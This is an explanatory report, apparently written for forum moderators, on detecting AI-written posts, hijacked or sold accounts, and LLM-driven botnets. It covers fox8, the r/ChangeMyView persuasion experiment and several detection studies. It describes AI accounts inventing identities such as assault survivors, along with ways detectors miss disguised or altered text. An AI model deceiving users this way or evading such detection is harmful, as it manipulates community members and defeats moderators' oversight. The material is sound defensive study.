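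In a larger test, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 each caught 97% of the fully machine-written texts. Among 9,687 English texts that the researchers trusted to be human, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. Gemini also flagged 0.5% of 812 news articles that appeared after the models' release and that Pangram rated human, though some of the flagged articles may be machine-written.

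These results are much better than the earlier ones, but the documents were also easier, averaging 751 words and including essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. A moderator could reasonably use such a model on a long post, or perhaps on a collection of an account's posts, but the test is weak evidence about replies of one or two sentences. The test also didn't focus on models fine-tuned to sound like a forum's members.

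Desai and colleagues also asked models to name the human author of a text. Given only one recent Reddit comment, Fable 5.2 named the right username 31% of the time, and 69% of the time for users with more than 500 posts in the past year. When it reported at least 25% confidence on the recent public texts in the study, it was right 87% of the time. This could help a moderator if the model confidently attributed a longtime member's new posts to somebody else. But if the model failed to name the member, that would mean little, because it also fails on 31% of comments by very active users.

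### Honest members who write with AI

Two errors matter most when the account belongs to a trusted member. A detector of machine writing can miss an impostor whose model sounds human, and it can flag a genuine member who polishes posts with AI. A more accurate detector may reduce the first error but can make the second more common, because polished posts do contain machine writing.

Suppose a forum has 1,000 established members. Fifty of them write their own posts and have a model improve the wording, and an impostor runs one other account with a model. Desai and colleagues counted any human text that had passed through a model as AI prose, even when the edits changed only about 2% of the words. Fable 5.2 labelled 81% of such texts as AI prose. At that rate, it would flag about 40 of the 50 honest members, probably the impostor, and almost nobody else. Nearly all the flagged accounts would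 have posted AI prose by that definition, but only about one in 41 would be an impostor's.

Detector developers classify AI-edited text differently. Pangram labels a text as AI-assisted only when the editing exceeds a certain amount, so its verdicts are not directly comparable with those of other detectors. Even so, *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of human-written abstracts after light editing by a model, while GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Both detectors missed more than 96% of AI-written abstracts that a service had disguised.

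At these rates, Pangram would flag honest members who polish their posts at least 16 times as often as impostors who disguise theirs (64% against less than 4%). If these were the only suspects, a flag would be evidence that the member was genuine. The rates come from academic abstracts and may not hold for forum posts, and many impostors won't bother with a disguise. But a moderator who bans members because of such a flag would mainly catch careless impostors and honest members.

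Detectors can also wrongly flag people who never use AI. *Style as a Confound* (2026) compared 135,389 academic documents before and after professional editing. The author and content stayed the same, but some detectors gave the edited version a higher AI score and others a lower one. The change was large enough to matter in practice for 7 of the 13 detectors.

*The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) examined about 60,000 Reddit posts. Among the roughly half that were long enough to compare at exactly 300 words, a detector flagged 1.7% of posts from autism communities and 1.2% of posts from general ones. The odds of a flag were about 50% higher for the autism communities after the researchers adjusted for other differences in the text. They knew where people had posted but not who was autistic. The detector dates from 2019 and targets GPT-2,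 so the exact figures are a poor guide to current products. Still, a community for people who write unusually would need to test a detector on its own members' posts before using it.

A forum might try to allow AI polishing but ban AI writing. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) found that detectors could not reliably separate the two in peer reviews. Part of the difficulty is that a model asked to polish a review may add new points, so a reviewer can break the rule by accident. Forum members could do the same, and some have good reasons to use a model. Dawkins and colleagues point out that models help people who aren't proficient in a forum's language write clearly, and they recommend treating a detector's result as one piece of evidence in a broader assessment.

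Judging who had a post's ideas separately from who wrote its prose could protect members who polish their posts with a model from the suspicion that a bot has taken over their accounts. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed the ideas to a person in 99% of the texts where a person had the ideas and a model wrote the prose. This would not expose a thief who decides what a stolen account should announce and has a model write it, because those announcements would also combine human ideas with AI prose.

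## Established accounts that change hands

When an established account changes hands, its name, badge and history are all genuine and only the operator is new. The defender's main advantage is the history, which shows how the account behaved before. A change point is the statistical term for the moment when a series of measurements shifts abruptly, and the defender looks for one in the account's record. Authorship verification, described earlier, compares a questioned text with known writing, so somebody must first decide which posts to question. A change-point search covers the whole history and produces a candidate date for the shift.

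### Theft and sale

Some thieves get accounts by deceiving their owners. Malwarebytes' *How the Reddit and Discord false report scam steals accounts* warns Reddit users against strangers who ask them to share a login code or change their account's email address to "fix" a report against them. Others look for weak logins. According to SecurityWeek's *Accounts of Reddit Moderators Hijacked in Pro-Trump Hack*, the hijackers seem to have picked moderators without two-factor login, then used their powers to alter communities and remove lower-ranking moderators.

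The victim of an account theft may notice strange posts and report them, but this does not always help. In *10-Year Reddit Account Hacked Despite 2FA*, the owner of an account with no previous violations says that someone used it to post pornography one night in October 2025. The owner changed the password and warned Reddit in the morning. Reddit suspended the account for vote manipulation that afternoon, made the ban permanent in the evening and rejected an appeal the next day. This is only the owner's version, but it shows why the date of a takeover matters. A moderator who knows the date can remove the posts made that night without banning a ten-year-old account.

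When an owner sells an account, there is no victim to report the change. 404 Media's *AI Is Poisoning Reddit to Promote Products and Game Google* describes a marketer who openly recommended buying old Reddit accounts with high karma, the site's running total of votes. It also describes a video that advised using "an aged Reddit account with a lot of trust" to keep an obviously commercial comment from being removed. Reddit told 404 Media that such manipulation breaks its rules. DomainTools' *Account Trafficking Websites in December 2024* lists several sites that advertise aged Reddit or Discord accounts. The adverts don't show how many accounts the sites sold, or whether they had any to sell.

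Larger counts exist only for social media. *Exploration of the Dynamics of Buy and Sale of Social Media Accounts* (Beluri, Stivala and colleagues, 2024) found 38,253 accounts for sale on 11 public marketplaces between February and June 2024. The median asking price was $14 for a Facebook account, $17 for one on X, $298 on Instagram and just over $750 on TikTok and YouTube. Verifying a new fake account can cost as little as 8 cents, according to *Cheap online fake accounts make misinformation a ‘thriving underground market’, study finds* (Min, 2025). Much of the price difference is probably due to followers, which matter less on a forum. Over 70% of the accounts whose profiles Beluri and colleagues could examine were less than about three and a half years old, so most of this market does not consist of ten-year members. The platforms had blocked at most 19.7% of the profiles, which is the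 share that had become inactive or disappeared for any reason.

Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, followed YouTube channels after their owners put them up for sale. A channel can change its name and videos but keeps a permanent ID, so the researchers could see what it became. One channel of entertaining facts, with 1.19 million subscribers, turned into a political news channel with no trace of its past. Of the resold channels, 53% spread content on subjects that YouTube regulates, such as finance and politics, and the channels tended to gain subscribers. In a separate sample of about 1.4 million channels, roughly 0.25% took on a new identity within three months. A lasting audience is therefore poor evidence that an account still has the same operator.

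*Misleading Repurposing on Twitter* (Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer, 2020) flagged about 106,000 accounts that may have gone through a similar change, often after a quiet period and the deletion of old tweets. Both studies looked for accounts that had taken on a new identity. But an impersonator who wants a moderator's standing will keep the moderator's name, and Reddit doesn't let users change account names. A quiet period and deleted posts could still be useful signs on a forum, though deletion also removes the material for comparison unless the forum keeps private copies.

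### Comparing each message with the account's past

*Towards Detecting Compromised Accounts on Social Networks* (Egele, Stringhini and colleagues, 2015) describes COMPA, a detector that builds a profile of an account's habits from at least ten earlier messages and compares each new message with that profile. The profile covers the hour of posting, the application that sent the message, the language, the topic, the websites linked to and the people addressed. On Facebook it also covers whether the account talks to people nearby.

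For a feature that every message has, such as language, a value the account has never used scores 1, and a value at least as common as the average scores 0. Any other value scores 1 minus its share of past messages. For example, if an account has written 12 messages in English and 9 in German, the average is 10.5 per language, so a new message scores 0 in English, 1 − 9/21 (0.57) in German, and 1 in Russian. COMPA then adds up the scores, weighting some features more than others, and flags the message if the total exceeds a threshold.

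COMPA, a system for detecting hijacked accounts, gave the sending application the largest weight on Twitter, 3.3, compared with 1.4 for the people addressed and 0.39 for the topic. In 2013, hijackers used the Associated Press account to announce falsely that an explosion at the White House had injured President Obama. The message was sent at a normal hour and in the usual language, but it lacked the usual link and came through Twitter's website instead of SocialFlow, the publishing tool the agency normally used. Forum moderators usually can't see which application or device sent a post, so they would lack COMPA's best evidence. Platforms can see it, and Reddit has locked accounts over activity that "did not correspond to the account's normal behavior", according to ITPro's *“Security concern” forces Reddit to lock users out of their accounts*.

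Egele and colleagues report that COMPA would have caught this hijacking and three others. But they set the threshold to catch all four, so the more informative result is how rarely COMPA flagged normal messages at that threshold. They checked the latest 100 messages from each of 78 prominent accounts, and for half of the accounts COMPA flagged at most two. For *The Guardian* it flagged 47, probably because several people with different habits ran the account.

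COMPA also correctly handled a fake hijacking. In 2013, the restaurant chain Chipotle posted twelve odd messages and pretended that somebody had broken into its account. COMPA did not flag them because their only notable difference from Chipotle's usual posts was that they mentioned no other users. A reader judging by content alone would have been fooled, as several news sites were.

Ordinary people have less consistent posting habits than news agencies. When the researchers checked one message from each of 64,368 randomly chosen users, COMPA flagged 4%. Suppose that 0.25% of a forum's accounts had changed hands, the share of YouTube channels that took on a new identity in three months. Even if COMPA caught all of them, only about one flag in 17 would be right. For ordinary users, the researchers therefore raised an alarm only when many accounts sent similar messages and enough of those messages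 broke their senders' habits. This rule works against spam campaigns but would miss a single stolen moderator account.

Whoever builds a profile also has to decide how much of the account's history to trust. If the profile keeps updating, a patient thief's posts gradually become part of the normal behaviour, but if it never updates, a member who moves abroad will look suspicious for years.

### Finding the moment a machine took over

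Kumarage, Garland and colleagues (2023), in *Stylometric Detection of AI-Generated Text in Twitter Timelines*, studied a hijacker who has a text generator write for a credible account. They wanted to know whether a machine had started writing and at which tweet. Their method uses only the text, so outsiders can apply it, and measures three groups of features in each tweet:

- **Phraseology:** the number of words, sentences and paragraphs, and how their lengths average out and vary.
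- **Punctuation:** the total amount, and the use of particular marks such as commas, question marks and hash signs.
- **Linguistic diversity:** how many different words appear within a moving window of text, and a standard readability score.

The search for the switch has four steps:

1. Put the account's tweets in date order and calculate every feature for each tweet. Each feature then gives a series of numbers, one per tweet.
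2. Search each series for change points with an algorithm called PELT.
3. If at least 15% of the features show a change point, conclude that the author changed.
4. Date the change to the tweet that most of these features agree on. If they don't agree, pick one of their change points at random.

PELT tries out ways of cutting a series into pieces and looks for the one with the smallest total of

cost of piece 1 + cost of piece 2 + … + β × number of cuts

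The cost of a piece is high if its numbers vary a lot, and β is a penalty that discourages needless cuts. Suppose six posts in a row contain 6, 5, 7, 2, 1 and 3 commas, and the cost is the sum of squared distances from the piece's average. The whole series has an average of 4 and a cost of 28. A cut after the third post gives two pieces that average 6 and 2 and cost 2 each. This saves 24, so PELT makes the cut if β is less than 24. PELT is fast because it discards possible cuts once they can no longer be part of the best solution.

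The 15% threshold is low, since the method has at most about two dozen features and only four need to agree. Kumarage and colleagues chose 15% because it located the switch most accurately.

They collected tweets written by people on vaccines, climate change and Covid-19, then fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-2 and one of GPT-Neo, an open model, on them to produce the machine-written tweets. They first tested whether detectors could tell timelines written entirely by people from timelines written entirely by a model. One used the style features, one was a fine-tuned language model called RoBERTa, and one combined the two.

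| Detector | 1 tweet | 5 tweets | 10 tweets | 20 tweets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style features alone | 77.1% | 89.1% | 90.9% | 95.8% |
| RoBERTa alone | 80.7% | 91.9% | 92.7% | 98.1% |
| RoBERTa with style features | 87.5% | 94.2% | 96.1% | 99.2% |

These are accuracies. The style features helped most on a single tweet, where RoBERTa had little to work with, and hardly mattered at 20.

To test the change-point method, the researchers built 250 timelines of 25 tweets, each begun by people and finished by a model. The method found the exact tweet where the model took over 82.2% of the time, and came within two tweets 89.2% of the time. Guessing would be right about 4% and 20% of the time. The nearest competitor, which ran PELT on the combined detector's scores, found the exact tweet 79.5% of the time, a difference of at most seven timelines.

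This result comes from outdated models, as GPT-2 dates from 2019. The larger models in the study were slightly harder to detect, and newer ones, such as the fine-tuned GPT-4o in *When Detection Fails*, are probably much harder.

The timelines were also artificial. The models learned to write about the right topics in the general style of tweets, but did not imitate the person whose timeline they continued. When a user had too few tweets, the researchers filled the human part with tweets by several users. So the study tested whether style features reveal a switch from people to a machine, which is easier than detecting a switch from one person to a machine imitating that person. The test would not cover a thief who writes the posts without AI, or an owner who already wrote with AI.

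Every mixed timeline contained exactly one switch, so the 82.2% doesn't measure how often the method would report a switch in an account that had none. It also averages over easy and hard cases, since the machine wrote anywhere from one tweet to 24. A moderator would want to detect the switch after the first or second machine-written post, when there is the least text to analyze.

### Change in what an account does

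*Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation* (Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne et al., March 2026) measures how an account's actions change, without using the wording of its posts. The method writes an account's activity as a string of symbols, where T is an original post, r is a repost, p is a reply and a dot is a pause. For example, "p.T.r" is a reply, a post and a repost with pauses between them. A second string records what each post contained, such as text, links, hashtags or pictures.

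The researchers cut each string into segments, either at pauses of more than an hour, by week or after every four actions. They compared each segment with the one before it or with everything before it. A change, in this study, is the distance between the two. One way to measure it is the cosine distance from the earlier section on style, applied to counts of symbols. Another uses compression:

distance = (C(ab) − smaller of C(a) and C(b)) / larger of C(a) and C(b)

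C(a) and C(b) are the compressed sizes of the two segments, and C(ab) is their size when compressed together. The distance is close to 0 if the second segment repeats the first one's patterns, because adding it takes hardly any extra space, and close to 1 if the segments have nothing in common.

Each account ends up with many distances. The method sorts them into ten bins from small to large for actions and another ten for content, and a classifier compares the 20 resulting numbers with those of accounts whose type it knows. The researchers used it on two problems:

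| Task | Accounts | F1 score | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telling bots from people on Twitter | 32,056 bots and 42,773 people | 0.86 | 0.92 for Botometer-v4, which uses over 1,000 features |
| Recognising members of influence campaigns | 32 campaigns, each with equal numbers of campaign and ordinary accounts | 0.88 on average | 0.76 for the best rival, which looks for synchronised posting |

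People's distances mostly fell between 0.1 and 0.3, so honest members change moderately. Some bots hardly changed, while others changed drastically. Accounts in the same campaign changed in similar ways, which made them recognisable as a group. The campaign scores ranged from 0.71 to 1.00. All the scores are slightly inflated, because the researchers tried several versions of the method and reported the best.

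The study did not include any accounts known to have changed hands, and the method as published would be a poor way to find them. It sorts distances into bins, which discards their order, so it cannot show when an account changed hands. A takeover may also have little effect on the results. An account with 300 posts has 75 segments of four and 74 comparisons between neighbours, and a single switch of operator affects only one of these comparisons. Comparing each segment with everything before it should work better, because the new operator's segments would keep differing from the old record for some time. A forum could also keep the distances in date order and run a change-point search on them, though this was not tried in the study.

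### Innocent reasons for a change

Egele and colleagues mention new software and new interests as reasons people change their habits, and Elmas and colleagues add new names and careers. Neither they nor the other researchers recorded why honest accounts changed, so the table below is an inference from what the detectors measure.

| Cause | What a detector would probably see | What would probably stay the same |
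|---|---|---|
| Illness | A long gap, then fewer and shorter posts at odd hours | Device, opinions, friends |
| New job | New posting hours and topics within a few days | Punctuation, phrasing, friends |
| New phone | An unfamiliar device, shorter paragraphs, different autocorrections | Hours, topics, friends |
| Writing with AI | A sudden shift in sentence length, punctuation and vocabulary | Device, hours, opinions |
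| Several people sharing an account | Repeated switches back and forth | Each person's own habits |
| Theft or sale | A new device, with hours, style and topics perhaps changing at once | Whatever the new operator copies |

Most innocent causes change only one kind of evidence, so changes in several kinds on the same day are more suspicious than a large change in one. This is only a rough guide. A new job may change a member's hours and phone at the same time, and a careful thief may keep the old hours and topics. The account of a member who returns after a long illness may look much like a dormant account that somebody has bought.

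An account holder who starts writing with AI is the hardest case for the method of Kumarage and colleagues. Like the style verifiers described earlier, the method would correctly report a new writer even though the account still has the same operator.

### Moltbook's leaked keys

A security fault can expose every account on a forum at once, as happened on Moltbook, the forum for AI agents described earlier. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that its researchers found the site's main database open to anyone on 31 January 2026. It contained the access keys of about 1.5 million agent accounts, and anyone with a key could post and send messages as that agent, including agents with high karma and well-known characters. Wiz warned Moltbook, which closed the last gap about three hours later. Wiz does not report any misuse of the keys, but another security researcher had found the same fault independently,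 so others could have too.

Nolan (2026) notes in *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* that an attacker would not have needed to log in. A check for unusual logins might therefore have found nothing, and the real operator, who would have kept access, might not have noticed. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* concludes that such mistakes make impersonation scalable and identities ambiguous.

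A change-point search would also have been less reliable on Moltbook than on a forum for people. An agent's operator can replace the underlying model overnight, which may abruptly change the agent's style even though the account has the same owner. An attacker who ran the same model might sound much like the original agent. In Roytburg and Ippolito's experiment, the wording of simulated agents revealed their model far more often than their character, which suggests that false alarms and missed takeovers would both be common.

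The open database also let anyone edit existing posts. Wiz changed one as a test, and could still edit posts after the first repairs had hidden the keys. An intruder could therefore have rewritten an agent's old posts to match the new ones, removing the change point from the record. Keeping copies of old posts in a form that can't be altered with the account's key would protect against this.

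## The fox8 botnet and detectors built for AI-run accounts

In spring 2023, Yang and Menczer, two researchers at Indiana University, identified 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to post text written by ChatGPT. They named the group fox8, after one of the websites it promoted, in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023). It was a botnet, a group of accounts that one operator runs largely through software. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so the operator may have bought or stolen them, although the researchers had no evidence either way.

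They also had no trusted record of each account's past behavior, so they could not look for a change of operator. Botnet detectors instead compare accounts with one another or with known bots. This can work well against a group like fox8 but helps much less against a single impostor.

### The slip that exposed the accounts

ChatGPT refused some requests with a standard message in which it called itself an AI language model. The fox8 operator's software sometimes posted these refusals as tweets. Yang and Menczer searched for the phrase "as an ai language model" and found 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts, posted between October 2022 and April 2023. They checked a sample of 100 of these accounts by hand and found that 76 probably belonged to people who were quoting or reposting ChatGPT.

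Some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets. Somebody had registered all three within two days in February 2023. The sites shared an IP address, took their articles from real publishers and urged visitors to install suspicious software. The researchers counted an account as part of the botnet if it appeared in their search results and had linked to one of these sites.

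The search could therefore find only accounts that had posted the phrase, and the operator may have had others that never did. Self-revealing tweets were rare even among the accounts the researchers caught, making up 1,205 of about 150,000 collected tweets, or less than 1%. About 81% of these were refusals to write harmful or hateful content, so accounts that posted only friendly chat were probably less likely to reveal themselves.

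The discovery of fox8 thus depended on its operator not checking what the software posted. Yang and Menczer called the botnet probably "the tip of the iceberg" and expected later operators to be more careful or to use models that refuse fewer requests.

### How the accounts supported one another

On average, each fox8 account followed about 13 others in the botnet, and about as many followed it back. Most accounts were close to that average, whereas follower counts among real people vary enormously. The even spread suggests that software assigned the connections.

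The researchers compared the botnet with the other 7,972 accounts from their search to check whether people with a common interest would interact in the same way. The chance that one fox8 account had replied to another was 0.2%, compared with 0.016% for two accounts in the comparison group. Reposts showed a similar pattern. The botnet also replied to and reposted outsiders, mostly accounts about cryptocurrency.

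The fox8 accounts had similar mixes of activity, averaging about 26% original tweets, 36% replies and 38% reposts, while human accounts varied much more. Many fox8 accounts also posted selfies that the operator had copied from Instagram and other sites.

These patterns are easy to see once somebody has gathered the accounts together, as with pairs of human sockpuppets, but much harder to see in a single account. Yang and Menczer report that even experts could not easily tell whether an individual fox8 account was a bot.

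Existing detectors did badly too. Botometer, a Twitter bot detector trained before ChatGPT existed, rated nearly all of the accounts as human. The text detector GPTZero gave a near-zero probability of machine writing even to tweets in which ChatGPT had identified itself. OpenAI's classifier gave those tweets high scores, but its scores for the botnet's other tweets were spread across the whole range.

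### How TRACE-Bot works

*TRACE-Bot*, published in April 2026, is a detector built for LLM-driven accounts. It combines three kinds of evidence about each account:

1. **Profile data.** This covers the account's name, biography, location, pictures, creation date, numbers of followers and posts, verification status, and privacy and language settings.
2. **The sequence of actions.** The software writes O for an original post, R for a repost and P for a reply, in date order, so an account's history might begin OPPRO. It then compresses this string and records two numbers, the compressed size and the compressed size divided by the original size.
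3. **Signs of AI-written text.** Two detectors score every post. One is Fast-DetectGPT, described earlier, and the other is GLTR, an older tool that also measures how predictable the words are. For each detector, the software calculates the account's average, highest and lowest scores, how much the scores vary, and the share of posts above a threshold.

The software then processes words and numbers separately. GPT-2, the 2019 language model, turns the text of the profile into a list of numbers. A small neural network does the same with the numerical evidence, after putting every measurement on a common scale:

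scaled value = (value − average in the training data) / standard deviation in the training data

Without this step, a follower count in the thousands would outweigh a compression ratio between 0 and 1. The software joins the two lists end to end, and a final network converts them into a probability that the account is a bot. The software trains all of these parts on accounts with known labels, so it learns which combinations matter instead of relying on fixed rules.

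### Does compression measure regularity?

The compression step relies on software being more repetitive than people. A repetitive record has a low ratio by the definition above, although the paper calls the ratio high.

Fox8 may be a counterexample. Yang and Menczer suspect that the operator's software chose each action at random, with fixed odds. Entropy is roughly the number of bits needed per action after ideal compression. With three kinds of action, the maximum is 1.58 bits, and fox8's average mix gives about 1.56. An account that chose at random in those proportions would have an almost incompressible record and would look less regular than a person who mostly reposts.

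The compressed size also depends on the number of actions. In the *TRACE-Bot* data, human accounts had about 191 tweets each and fox8 accounts about 131. A classifier can use that difference without learning anything about regularity.

### What each kind of evidence adds

The researchers tested the detector on two datasets. Fox8-23 contains the 1,140 fox8 accounts and the same number of human accounts. BotSim-24 contains about 2,900 accounts, including AI agents run in a simulation. The researchers randomly split each dataset into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table gives F1 scores for the full detector and for versions with some of the evidence removed.

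| Evidence used | Fox8-23 | BotSim-24 |
|---|---|---|
| All three kinds | 0.985 | 0.976 |
| Profile and actions | 0.980 | 0.985 |
| Profile and AI-text signs | 0.974 | 0.946 |
| Actions and AI-text signs | 0.927 | 0.785 |
| Profile only | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| Actions only | 0.874 | 0.447 |
| AI-text signs only | 0.835 | 0.795 |

The profile alone worked as well as the full detector on Fox8-23 and better on BotSim-24. The difference on BotSim-24 is small. The published scores imply 4 errors in 400 test accounts with the profile alone and 10 with the full detector. Still, the results don't support the researchers' conclusion that the detector works well because it combines all three kinds of information.

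The actions were much weaker evidence. On BotSim-24, a detector that used only the actions caught 72 of 200 bots and wrongly flagged 50 of 200 people.

It is also unclear which BotSim-24 accounts were the bots. *TRACE-Bot* lists 1,000 people and 1,906 bots, while *BotDMM* (Duan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same dataset as Reddit data with 1,907 people and 1,000 bots. If *TRACE-Bot* reversed the labels, its false accusations on that dataset are really missed bots, and vice versa.

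Treating words and numbers separately did help on Fox8-23. When the researchers removed the network for numerical evidence, the detector still caught 225 of the 228 bots in the test, but it wrongly flagged 34 people, up from 4. That evidence includes follower and post counts, so this may be another sign of how much the profile matters.

### A detector that uses the network

*TRACE-Bot* uses the number of followers an account has but not who they are. BotDMM, the detector by Duan and colleagues, also examines the connections. For each period in an account's history, it summarises what the account wrote, including the grammatical structure of its meaning, and which accounts it was connected to. The summary of connections includes information from neighbouring accounts and gives more weight to the ones that seem most relevant.

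The two summaries overlap, because accounts with similar interests tend to connect. BotDMM therefore subtracts part of what they share:

new **c** = **c** − β × sim(**c**, **s**) × **s** / |**s**|

Here **c** is the summary of the content, **s** is the summary of the connections, and sim is their cosine similarity, or 1 minus the cosine distance described earlier. The researchers set β to 0.5 and apply the same correction to **s**. The correction raised accuracy only from 88.0% to 88.3%, or about four more accounts classified correctly in a test of nearly 1,200.

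BotDMM sorted accounts into people, older bots and LLM-driven bots with 88.3% accuracy, compared with 85.6% for the best competing detector. Removing the part that analyses connections between accounts lowered its accuracy by about one percentage point, to 87.3%. On BotSim-24, where it only had to separate bots from people, its accuracy was 95.4%.

The LLM-driven bots that Duan and colleagues used were partly artificial. They took 3,000 older Twitter bots, replaced their tweets and profiles with text from Chirper.ai, a social site populated by AI characters, and used an algorithm to rearrange accounts' connections. The detector may have learned to recognise Chirper.ai text or traces of that procedure, neither of which would appear in a real forum.

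### Why high scores can mislead

A random split puts accounts from the same operator into both the training and test sets. About 684 fox8 accounts would have been in the training data for *TRACE-Bot* and 228 in the test. The test therefore measured whether the detector could recognise more accounts from a botnet it was trained on. That is useful after a forum has found part of a botnet, but it doesn't show whether the detector would recognise a new operator's accounts. With a tenth of the training labels, the detector had an F1 score of about 0.90, as one might expect if the accounts all followed one template.

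The human accounts in Fox8-23 are also a poor substitute for a forum's members. Yang and Menczer took 285 from each of four older datasets, whose tweets other researchers had collected years before ChatGPT, so the "human" text was unlikely to have come from a chatbot. But some fox8 accounts dated from 2023, so a detector that uses creation dates could identify those as bots from the date alone. Topics could also help it identify bots, since most fox8 biographies mentioned cryptocurrency. These differences may partly explain why detection from the profile alone worked so well.

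Xiong and colleagues raise similar objections in their August 2026 review. They advise caution about accuracies above 98%, because training and test accounts may share a repost network or a burst of activity. They also want researchers to test detectors on "active-benign" users, who post as often as bots but do not coordinate. In a forum, these would include the moderators. A detector trained without such examples may treat heavy activity as suspicious.

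Testing on equal numbers of bots and people inflates precision further. On Fox8-23, the full *TRACE-Bot* wrongly flagged 4 of 228 people and caught 225 of 228 bots. If 1% of a forum's accounts were bots and these rates stayed the same, only about 36% of the flagged accounts would be bots.

Yang and Menczer tested a detector on accounts outside its benchmark. They averaged the scores that OpenAI's text classifier gave to each account's tweets and chose the threshold that best separated the fox8 accounts from the human ones, which gave an F1 score of 0.84. They then applied the same threshold to 1,986 randomly chosen Twitter accounts from May 2023, and it flagged 815, or 41%. The researchers examined the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious.

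The benchmark results had partly hidden the problem. If the detector's scores follow bell curves with the reported averages and spreads, the threshold caught about 97% of the bots but also wrongly flagged about 34% of the people, which matches the F1 score of 0.84. At that false-positive rate, the detector would have flagged about 670 of the 1,986 accounts even if all of them were human. Many of the other false alarms came from accounts with only one or two short tweets in English. "Thank you" and "amen" each scored over 60, above the threshold of 52.7.

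### Testing across time and platforms

Xiong and colleagues argue that researchers should train detectors on older data and test them on newer data, for example on discussions of successive elections. They also recommend training on one platform and testing on another, such as X and Mastodon. The review doesn't estimate how much performance would drop, but Botometer's near-zero recall on fox8 gives some idea of how large the drop can be when a new kind of bot appears.

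Detectors can also fail when applied to a different community on the same platform. *Boosting Bot Detection via Heterophily-Aware Representation Learning and Prototype-Guided Cluster Discovery* (2025) divided one dataset into ten communities and tested detectors on communities missing from their training data. Detectors that learned from labelled accounts and their connections did not generalize well. Methods that first learned general patterns from unlabelled data did better.

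Qiao, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Social Bot Detection via Multi-Granularity Summarization and Domain-Invariant Learning*, trained a detector on 13 older datasets and tested it on two newer ones. A language model summarises each account's posts by theme, sentiment, emotion, style and purpose, so that accounts from different datasets have the same format. One part of the system then predicts which dataset each account came from, and training adjusts the rest of the system to make that prediction less accurate while still separating bots from people. This makes the detector less likely to rely on clues that reveal only the source of the data, such as a 2023 creation date. They report better results than rival methods on the two newer datasets.

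A detector can also keep up by continuing to learn after deployment. Xiong and colleagues warn that it may then treat its own false alarms as confirmed cases and gradually suppress legitimate minority voices. A forum could reduce this risk by training only on cases that a person has decided, but this would be slower, and the detector would learn the moderators' mistakes.

### One impostor in one forum

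Fox8's accounts could be detected as a group because they resembled and supported one another. A patient impostor with one account in one forum has no such partners there, and the forum probably has no earlier examples of that operator's work.

The profile data that provided the strongest evidence in the *TRACE-Bot* experiments would probably help an impostor avoid detection. The paper's example of a correctly detected bot was an account called "BTC Hope", which had a biography full of trending hashtags and followed far more accounts than followed it. A stolen or copied profile looks genuine, and an invented person's profile may look more convincing every year. The sequence of actions is also less informative on forums without reposts, where it contains only posts and replies. An honest moderator who welcomes newcomers and opens a discussion thread every Monday may have a more regular pattern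 of activity than the impostor.

Other evidence does not depend on finding a group of accounts. A forum can look for names that resemble a member's and for abrupt changes in an account's record. To detect an invented person, investigators can check the account's claims against outside sources. They might have traced a stolen selfie to its owner even if fox8 had been a single account. But Yang and Menczer noted in 2023 that software could already generate faces that people could not recognise as fake, so failing to find an original photo proves little.

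One careless post can still expose an account, but context matters because most accounts that posted ChatGPT's standard phrase were not bots. A moderator might quote a refusal as a joke, whereas a refusal posted as the moderator's reply to an ordinary question suggests that software wrote it. That doesn't suggest that somebody has stolen the account.

An account that appears to act alone in one forum may belong to a group spread across several. If the fox8 operator had placed one account in each of 1,140 forums, no forum's moderators would have seen the group, but a platform that hosted all the forums could still have compared the accounts' logins and the websites they linked to. Independent forums would have to share their records to do this, which would expose their members' data to more people.

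An impostor who wants to profit from a member's trust usually has to ask for something, such as money, a password or moderator powers. A forum can require confirmation of such requests through a channel the account does not control, such as a phone call. This works for a single account, whether a person or a machine wrote the request. It would not catch an impostor who only wants to influence opinion and never asks for anything.

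## The undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used accounts to post AI-written comments on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit community with about 3.8 million members, without telling the members, the moderators or Reddit. The accounts only tried to change people's opinions and did not ask them for anything.

People who post on r/ChangeMyView state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Every direct reply has to challenge the opinion in some way, and if a comment changes the poster's view, the poster awards its writer a "delta". This gave the researchers a willing audience and a ready-made measure of persuasion. The community's rules already banned undisclosed AI content.

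The published totals differ. The moderators counted about 1,700 comments, while The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives 1,783 comments and 137 deltas. Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) reports 1,532 comments by 33 accounts in an archive that the moderators released with Reddit's permission. The researchers' own draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), covers only 1,061 posts, but they wrote it while the experiment was still running.

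### Invented lives

The accounts invented people instead of copying real members. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one that claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, in a discussion of sexual violence against men. Another argued "as a Black man" against the Black Lives Matter movement, and a third claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. The moderators' list, reproduced in Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Mods Accuse AI Researchers Of Impersonating Sexual Assault Victims*, also includes a trauma counsellor and a patient who had received poor care in a foreign hospital.

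Jaidka and Ahmed had a language model label every comment in the archive, and it found a first-person claim to some identity in 657 of them (42.9%). They checked 100 of the model's identity labels and found no systematic errors. They also report that the accounts appealed to authority, including personal experience, much more often than people on the forum usually do. But the human figures come from earlier studies, so the gap may partly reflect differences in topic or counting method.

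A moderator can hardly test these claims one at a time, because asking members to prove they were assaulted would be cruel and would drive away real survivors. It is easier to look for contradictions, which can expose human liars as well as AI accounts. The 657 comments average about 20 per account, so a moderator could read an account's whole history and check whether its claims could all be true of one person.

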